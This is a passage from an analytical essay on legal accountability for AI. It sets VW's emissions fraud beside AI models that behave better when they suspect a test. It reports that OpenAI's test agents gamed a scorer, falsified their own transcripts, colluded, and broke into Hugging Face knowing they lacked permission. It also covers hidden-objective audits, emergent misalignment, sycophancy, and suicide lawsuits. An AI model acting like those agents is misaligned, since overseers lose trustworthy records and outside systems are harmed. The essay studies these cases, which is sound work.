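He called one of them the deterrence trap. Suppose a fraud would earn $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of discovery. Only a penalty above $10 billion would deter a company that simply weighed costs and benefits, and a company worth $5 billion cannot pay that much. VW could afford its $20 billion American bill, but at the same odds the expected cost of that bill is only $2 billion.

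Coffee also observed that managers' interests differ from their company's. A manager who will lose his job if a project fails may take a risk that is terrible for the company, especially if any penalty would come years later. VW's supervisors approved the software in 2006, and the company pleaded guilty more than ten years later. The fine falls largely on shareholders, and perhaps on workers and customers who did nothing wrong, while the company may recover little from individual managers. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that Audi's former chief executive, Rupert Stadler, was to pay VW €4.1 million toward damage of about €300 million attributed to him. A court has since ruled the shareholders' approval of that deal invalid.

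The size of VW's criminal fine also depended heavily on negotiation. Prosecutors estimated the loss, then halved it to $8.5 billion because a trial would have been risky for both sides. Under federal guidelines, they multiplied this by two to four for the company's culpability, giving a range of $17 billion to $34 billion. They took about 20% off the bottom of the range for cooperation and subtracted $11 billion for what VW was already paying to customers and to an environmental trust, which left $2.8 billion. Giving VW credit for those payments seems reasonable, since victims need the money more than the Treasury does, but a manager in 2006 could hardly have predicted the result.

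Research on whether fines deter companies is mixed. In 2005, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that an additional fine on one American pulp or paper mill cut water pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. A 2014 review of corporate crime research, led by the criminologist Sally Simpson, found little evidence that punishment alone deters such crime, and better results where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. These findings are compatible if fines work best when companies expect regulators to notice a violation. The mills had to monitor and report their discharges, whereas VW's software was designed to prevent detection. VW's civil settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed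 the fraud. This testing may do more than the fine to prevent another fraud.

Kolt is cautious about treating corporations as a reassuring precedent. In *Superintelligence and Law*, he calls the law's record of governing organizations more powerful than any individual, "to put it diplomatically, mixed". The VW case supports his caution. Prosecutors eventually won, but the cars had been on sale for about six years before anyone outside caught the company, and exposing the fraud still required an employee to disobey orders.

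Kolt questions whether sanctions would deter AI agents. Kolt also warns that corporations have used their legal status to influence the laws that govern them, sometimes against the public interest, and that agents with broad legal rights could do the same. For now, the larger concern is probably that AI companies will do this for themselves.

### When a model recognizes a test

AI models can also detect when they are being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, described the same ability in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity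 associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so its good behavior seems to have depended partly on the suspicion that it was being tested.

An AI model that behaves differently when tested resembles VW's cars, and *Superintelligence and Law* warns that this behavior makes evaluations much less informative. But the cause can be very different. VW's engineers decided to write the software, argued about it and left e-mails. A model can learn from its training text what tests look like, and learn to behave differently in them because training rewarded different behavior there, without anyone having planned it. A prosecutor who subpoenaed the developer's messages might find only that employees were surprised by the model's behavior.

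Experts can also read engine software more easily than an AI model's weights. In 2017, computer scientists led by Moritz Contag examined the engine software of VW's cars and found the conditions it used to recognize a test. No one can yet search a model's weights for such a rule in the same way, although experiments like Anthropic's can show whether suspicion of a test affects the model's behavior.

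Regulators could also study models in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. This avoids the problem of an artificial test, but it is harder than measuring exhaust. A sensor can detect nitrogen oxides from any car on any road, but someone has to judge whether a model's answer was deceptive, and the relevant conversations may be private. VW's cars polluted on every ordinary trip, so an hour's drive was enough to reveal the cheating, while a model might misbehave only once in a million conversations.

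### Who could play Liang's part

The counterpart to the cooperating employee is less clear, though the most obvious candidates are the developer's own employees. Since January 2026, California has protected workers at large AI developers who report certain serious dangers. Such a worker could help prove what the company knew by revealing that managers had ignored a warning. But a worker who didn't understand the model's behavior couldn't explain it, and a company run by AI agents might have no such worker.

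Investigators could also question the model. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried something like a plea bargain, training a version of GPT-5 to write a separate confession after its answer. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting to a broken instruction carried no penalty, and the model usually admitted it. This is promising for misconduct that the model can recognize. But researchers can reward honesty reliably only where they can check the facts, and a model cannot confess the reason it acted if it has no access to that reason, whereas Liang could describe a plan he had helped to carry out.

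Investigators could also question other instances of the model, but these would make poor witnesses against each other. Schmidt and his bosses had different memories and interests, so each had reason to contradict the other. Instances with the same weights may all give the same wrong explanation, and none would get a shorter sentence for testifying against the others. They can still differ in what they have seen and done, so an inquiry like the one into OpenAI's agents in 2026 has to start from the records they leave. A model from another company would be more independent, but closer to an expert witness than to an insider.

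## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in: an inquiry into machine motives

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Three outside researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to find out what the agents had done and why. The researchers had the reasoning the agents wrote out as they acted, a kind of evidence the Volkswagen prosecutors lacked, but they could not question the model behind most of the attack.

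### What the agents did

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198.

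OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but on July 8 some of them found a way to exchange messages. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents joined the exchange. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

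The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity, and the company's staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

### Three investigators and six days

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They made three visits of about two days each and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze the records.

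OpenAI also agreed with them on the limits of the inquiry. It covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. It did not cover how training had produced the behavior, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fell outside the dates the inquiry covered.

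OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the text discloses every removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that the investigators worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The investigators stand by their findings. Someone investigating a human employee would have the same worry if they needed the employer's permission for access.

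The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They checked these by picking messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much broader set, which raised the figure to a little over 90%.

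The broader set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that did not match what had happened. The agents were developing a way to fool the scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry, describes every falsification the investigators saw as an easy-to-notice test. But investigators tend to notice the easy ones, and METR could not rule out that it had missed others.

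### What the agents wanted

OpenAI (2026) gave its first explanation on July 21, two days after the alarm. It said all evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and had gone to Hugging Face to steal one.

METR reached a somewhat different conclusion. It used an AI model to label the reasons written down by 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

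| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. These figures are rough because METR did not have time to check the labels in detail and the two motives overlap. A record of an earlier attempt, for example, might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. But METR's explanation fits the agents' behavior better, since they already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate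 solution to steal.

The agents' motive matters to an engineer because it affects which fix might have worked. If they wanted only the answers, hiding the answers better might have prevented the attack, but if they feared the scorer, telling them how it worked might have stopped them. The motive matters less to a criminal lawyer, because someone who breaks into a school to learn how the exam is graded is as guilty as someone who breaks in to copy the answers.

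A lawyer would be more interested in whether the agents knew they had no permission. METR found that they often did. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. In a case against a human hacker, such a note would be strong evidence of that knowledge.

### The agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. One judged another agent's activity on Hugging Face malicious and concluded that it should stay away. OpenAI quotes a second, which saw others breaking into Hugging Face's machines and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others objected only to particular tactics. When an agent asked whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the e-mail probably took part in the attack anyway.

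Of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead when a peer sent it "GO" and a six-minute deadline. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did, so the inquiry had no informant like the Volkswagen employee who told regulators the truth.

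If one member of a human gang walks away, a jury may infer that the others could have done so too. The inference is different for agents that share the same weights, because they have the same character. If one refuses, the cause must be its situation, such as the messages it had read, or the randomness in how models choose their words. A developer can change the situation. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is encouraging about safeguards, but it also means that the model was still disposed to attack and the safeguards were suppressing that disposition.

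### The suspect that OpenAI locked away

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to research. The investigators could not question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. These restrictions were a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into several computer systems, but they also made the most useful piece of evidence unavailable.

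The agents wrote their reasoning while they were still deciding what to do, whereas detectives usually interview a suspect after the event, when he has had time to prepare a story. The agents also seem to have made no effort to falsify their reasoning, although they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions. In these respects, a chain of thought is more like the e-mails that Volkswagen's engineers sent each other in 2006 than like testimony.

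An agent's written reasoning can still leave out causes, as models' explanations often do. OpenAI later found an important cause in a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents in that run had increasingly tried complex ways of cheating, such as searching for hidden files, and the training had reinforced this. A model does not remember its training as a person remembers school, so an agent could write down everything it was considering and never mention this. The investigators could not have found this cause in the transcripts, and their agreement with OpenAI did not let them look for it in the training.

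Access to the model would also have allowed a counterfactual test, like the one for hiring software. An investigator could load an agent's transcript up to just before it joined the attack, change one thing and let the agent continue. The change could be a truthful message saying that nobody would check how the agent had obtained its flag. If most agents then handed in the flag and ignored Hugging Face, METR's account of the motive would be right. If they attacked anyway, the motive would be something else, whatever they had written. A few hundred runs would give a fairly precise answer.

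METR had called for this kind of access before its report came out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry must let investigators run every model involved, try to reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also test how leaving parts of the data out of training affects a model. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. OpenAI could presumably have let a few people run the model on isolated machines while keeping most of the benefit of locking it away.

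### A reader with a conflict of interest

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and three people could not have read them in six days, or even six months, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on this model.

METR acknowledges problems with the analysis agents. Some were ordinary mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's write-up failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review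 the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to protect other agents. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have caught them. The arrangement is like having a suspect's brother translate the wiretaps when nobody else speaks the language. He may well translate honestly, but he shares some of the suspect's habits of mind.

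This also bears on METR's main finding, since the same model probably labeled the motives. It would help to give the same transcripts to another company's model and have people read the passages where the two disagree. The second model might share some of the first one's blind spots, because developers train their models on much of the same text, but it would have had no part in the attack.

### Searching for an objective on purpose

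An inquiry into a model's motives is hard to evaluate when nobody knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by giving a model a motive themselves. They trained it to pursue whatever the automatic graders used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. Its training included invented documents about the graders' quirks, such as rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit its objective when asked.

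Four teams then audited the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams used several methods, including searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity.

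This supports the view that AI can be easier to examine than people, because no detective can search everything a suspect has ever read. But the auditors had some advantages that a real inquiry would lack. They knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that practically described it. A motive that emerges from millions of rewarded attempts at different tasks may not be described in any document. The study also suggests that the terms of access matter a great deal. METR's investigators had the agents' private reasoning, which helped greatly, but for the main model they had neither the weights nor the training data, and could not even exchange messages with it, as the study's unsuccessful team could.

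### When an agent's act is intentional

Even a complete inquiry would not settle what it means for a model to intend something. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined intention by behavior rather than consciousness. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, someone who drives to a shop to get milk would stay at home if there were already milk in the fridge, so a person who would still go wants something else from the trip.

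On this test, the agents probably intended to get into Hugging Face's systems. If someone had given them access, they would have had no reason to break in. They probably did not intend to harm the company, because harm to Hugging Face would not have helped them with the scorer. Human burglars often don't intend to harm the homeowner either, and courts convict them without asking whether they did. The main American hacking statute likewise punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, even if they don't want to damage it.

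The test is attractive because someone with access to the model could run it as an experiment. It is less helpful for deciding what should happen next. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. A court could, in theory, treat the agents as employees and attribute their intentions to the company, as the Supreme Court did with a railroad manager in 1909. But that manager had been convicted too. Extending the rule to software would make a company guilty of an intentional crime that no person intended, and it seems better for a legislature to make that decision than for a court to make it by analogy.

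### California's suit

California has avoided these questions by suing over OpenAI's conduct rather than its agents' motives. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or seriously interferes with the community at large, and that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices.

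AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". Because of the word "knowingly", the state of mind of OpenAI's staff may still matter, but lawyers can investigate that in the usual way, with e-mails and witnesses. The court would not have to decide whether the agents wanted answers, information about the scorer, or anything at all.

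Much of the evidence on foreseeability comes from OpenAI itself. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool flagged similar activity on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated, made repairs and restarted its tests on July 7, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board.

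OpenAI has also conceded that it already had a system for monitoring chains of thought, which it used in many of its training runs and for most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is strong evidence for a plaintiff who has to show that a reasonable company would have taken more care.

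OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed technical and independent reports, and has strengthened its safeguards. The point about other labs could also hurt OpenAI, because if the whole industry knew that agents sometimes break out of tests, the danger was easier to foresee. The fact that other companies took no better precautions doesn't settle the matter either, since Judge Learned Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that an entire industry can be careless.

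OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it foresaw some cheating but not a break-in at another company. The agents combined several previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain the agents. Whether this argument succeeds may depend on how broadly the court describes the danger. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim, but by early July it had evidence that its agents were getting onto the internet without permission, and it was about to test how well they could hack.

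OpenAI probably can't defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own. It has described the incident as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", and a company might once have offered that as an excuse, but California's section 1714.46 now bars that defense. The section covers cases in which the AI harmed the plaintiff, so it would fit a suit by Hugging Face better than one the state brings for the public, and OpenAI may dispute whether it applies. The argument would be weak even without the statute, because Bonta says OpenAI should have guarded against agents acting on their own.

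## The chatbot harm lawsuits: whether liability changes what a model is disposed to do

When a plaintiff sues the company, as California did after the Hugging Face attack, the court doesn't have to work out the model's motives. But a judgment orders the company to pay money or change its practices, and the model stays the same unless the company changes it. The best available evidence on whether companies make such changes comes from a group of lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to harm themselves.

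### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. He grew attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after an affectionate exchange in which the character urged him to "come home". In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Google had employed the founders before they started the company, supplied it with computing power and later rehired them.

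Garcia's claims included product defect, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive marketing. The defendants argued that the app is not a product and that a chatbot's words are speech, which users have a constitutional right to receive. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that a language model's output is speech. She also accepted that Google might have knowingly assisted the alleged wrongdoing, partly because its own researchers had warned that users might read too much into such a system's words. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so none of this was a finding of fact.

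Conway treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is a good one for language models because, although an age check is clearly separate from the conversation, a character's insistence that it is a real person is both a design choice and something the character says. Conway's distinction also leaves a company more exposed to liability for the features around a model than for what the model is disposed to say.

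Goldman expected the defendants to fight harder once there was evidence to argue about, but they settled. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the January 2026 agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

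### Adam Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They later added a claim that OpenAI had changed its written rules from telling the model to refuse such conversations to telling it to continue them.

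OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said in a filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), that Raine had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Causation is hard to prove in all these cases. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, roughly 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would have died by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. So a death after a troubling conversation proves little by itself, and a court has to look closely at the conversation. The court will have an unusually complete record of what the chatbot said, and an expert could test what a differently trained model would have said instead,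 but not what Raine would have done in response.

The cases are still at an early stage. A San Francisco judge agreed in February to group 12 of them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more in litigation that could last for years. Some suits concern more than suicide. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing in federal court, where a judge refused in April to halt the case in favor of the state proceedings (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI also faces a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone,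 according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to flatter users and make them dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

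*Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that policies should apply to the whole industry, not just one company.

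A deception claim is probably easier to prove than a wrongful death claim, because a state can focus on what OpenAI told parents and doesn't have to show why a particular child died. But OpenAI could also comply more easily, by promising less in its advertising and leaving the model as it is. This may be why the states are also asking for changes to ChatGPT.

### From a lawsuit to a model

For liability to change a model's dispositions, four things have to happen:

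1. The company expects to pay damages if its model causes harm.

2. It decides that preventing the harm is worth the cost.

3. Its engineers turn that decision into a training target, meaning something a computer can score.

4. Training toward the target gives the model the disposition the company wanted.

Courts deal almost entirely with the first of these, and economists have studied it most. Their standard model, which goes back to work by John Prather Brown in 1973, has a company spend an amount x on care, such as testing, filters or delayed releases. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of causing a harm of size h. If it must pay for the whole harm, it chooses x to minimize

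x + p(x)h

The company therefore keeps spending more on care until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected damages. This is also the best choice for society, because the company is treating its victims' losses as its own.

For example, suppose the harm would be $400 million and its probability is 1/x when the company spends x million dollars. Spending $10 million leaves a 10% chance of harm, and spending $20 million leaves 5%. A company that expects to pay for all of the harm minimizes its total expected cost by spending $20 million. But suppose it expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, perhaps because most victims never sue, or because they settle cheaply when they can't prove causation. It then minimizes x + p(x)h/4, so it spends only $10 million.

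| | Expects to pay all of the harm | Expects to pay a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $20 million | $10 million |
| Probability of harm | 5% | 10% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $40 million |
| Expected damages the company pays | $20 million | $10 million |
| Care plus expected harm | $40 million | $50 million |

The company is $20 million better off, but its victims now expect to bear $30 million in uncompensated losses. A company too poor to pay what it owes has the same distorted incentive.

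These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court sets reasonable care at $20 million, the company in the example spends $20 million to comply. If it spends only $10 million, it also expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it saves nothing. It will comply as long as it expects to pay more than a quarter of the harm its carelessness causes. Negligence therefore preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability does when some victims don't sue. But a court has to know what reasonable care would have been, and even engineers often disagree about which precautions work for language models.

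It is hard to say what share AI companies expect to pay. The defendants in Garcia's case did not publish the terms of their settlement, so other companies can learn little from it. They can learn more from Meta's recent settlement over children's safety on social media. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts it at $18 billion, which is large enough for any AI company's board to notice.

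The cost of care also includes lost customers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. These customers were paying partly for the agreeableness that the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases consider dangerous.

### What the companies changed

Some important changes did not affect the models' weights. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026, it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applying stricter settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens that August. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats for everyone under 18 in November 2025.

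Measures like these can reduce harm whatever a model is disposed to say, much as a better cage makes a tiger safer to keep. They support the continuity reply's claim that law can work on conduct alone. They are also what one would expect if companies were responding to Conway's line between the app and its contents. But they depend on the company identifying the right people, and a lonely adult gets the model without these protections.

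These changes all came after families began to sue, but that doesn't prove the suits caused them. The best evidence that they did is that some of the changes closely match the plaintiffs' demands. The Raines asked the court to order age verification and parental controls, and OpenAI announced parental controls a week later. But OpenAI had already published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It couldn't have designed them all in a day, so it must have been working on some of them before the suit, though the suit may have hurried it.

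Companies were also under strong pressure from outside the lawsuits. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about their companion chatbots. In October California passed a law requiring such chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Meta offers a rough comparison. It also tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers that autumn, after a damaging news report rather than a wrongful death suit like the Raines', though it was already fighting many suits over its social media products. Without the lawsuits, companies would probably still have made these changes, but more slowly or less thoroughly.

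### Training on what a computer can score

In the clearest case of a company correcting a model's disposition, the pressure came from users rather than courts. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. Raine died two weeks before the release, so the update played no part in his death, though his parents allege that GPT-4o was too agreeable well before then.

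OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the new reward weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm their impression, and it released the update anyway.

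OpenAI's engineers wanted to please users and could count thumbs-up ratings, so the model learned to earn those ratings through flattery, which nobody at the company had asked for. A company that trains a model to avoid lawsuits faces a similar problem. It rarely learns what happened to a suicidal user, so it can't train directly on "do not make a suicidal person worse" and needs a substitute that a computer can score.

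In October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped it define good and bad responses, write examples and rate its models' responses. It estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that undesirable responses of this kind had fallen by 65% in real use.

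These large improvements suggest that a company can change how a model responds within months once it decides to. But OpenAI graded its own model against its own definition of a good answer, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so that definition is uncertain. A 65% fall in undesirable responses also does not show an equal fall in harm, because the worst effects may come from a long conversation in which each answer looks acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on, though it reported in October that its newer models did much better on this too.

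The more basic danger is that the model learns the behavior that earns a good score without learning the concern that led the company to measure it. OpenAI's defense in the Raine case unintentionally illustrates this. If ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, and also helped him plan his suicide, as his parents allege, then a grader that checked only for recommendations to seek help would have given it many good marks despite the harm.

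### How narrow training spreads

Training can also change behavior that nobody was trying to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions included, for example, dangerous advice or the claim that AIs should enslave humans, whereas none of the original GPT-4o's answers did.

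In a second, more informative version of the experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This training produced almost no misbehavior on the other questions. The code was the same, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about why the assistant was writing it. The original examples suggested a malicious character because the assistant was covertly sabotaging a user's program rather than helping a teacher.

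No sensible company would respond to a lawsuit by training on the deliberately bad examples used in the experiment, but a defensive company could produce a milder version of the same effect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a 2026 document that describes the character the company wants its model to have, gives the example of training a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the person. The model might learn more generally to put covering itself ahead of meeting people's needs. This is a conjecture, though a plausible one. If it is right, a badly designed response to liability could make a model look safer in the tested conversations while making it less caring everywhere else.

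### Warning employees and training a model

Suppose a telephone helpline loses a lawsuit and its manager tells the staff always to give distressed callers the number of a crisis service. The staff know why, so if a caller says she has just rung that number and nobody answered, a decent employee will stay on the line and look for someone else who can help, though the rule doesn't mention this. The manager can leave most of the rule's purpose unstated because her staff already share it.

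Some employees will follow only the letter of the rule, especially if they are afraid of being blamed, so the difference should not be exaggerated. A leading chatbot can explain the purpose of a crisis line better than most people, and Betley and colleagues' second experiment suggests that models do pick up the purpose their training examples imply. But the company can't assume that the model picked up the purpose the company intended, or that the model will act on it in a situation unlike the examples. The company has to find out by testing, whereas the manager can rely on human nature, at least with most of her staff.

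The company also has an advantage over a manager, because a successful change to a model's weights applies to every conversation the new version has. A manager has to persuade each employee, and some will forget.

### Kolt's doubts and the case for judging outcomes

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* usefully challenges the expectation that the usual ways people control those who act for them will transfer to AI. It considers three of these methods and finds problems with each.

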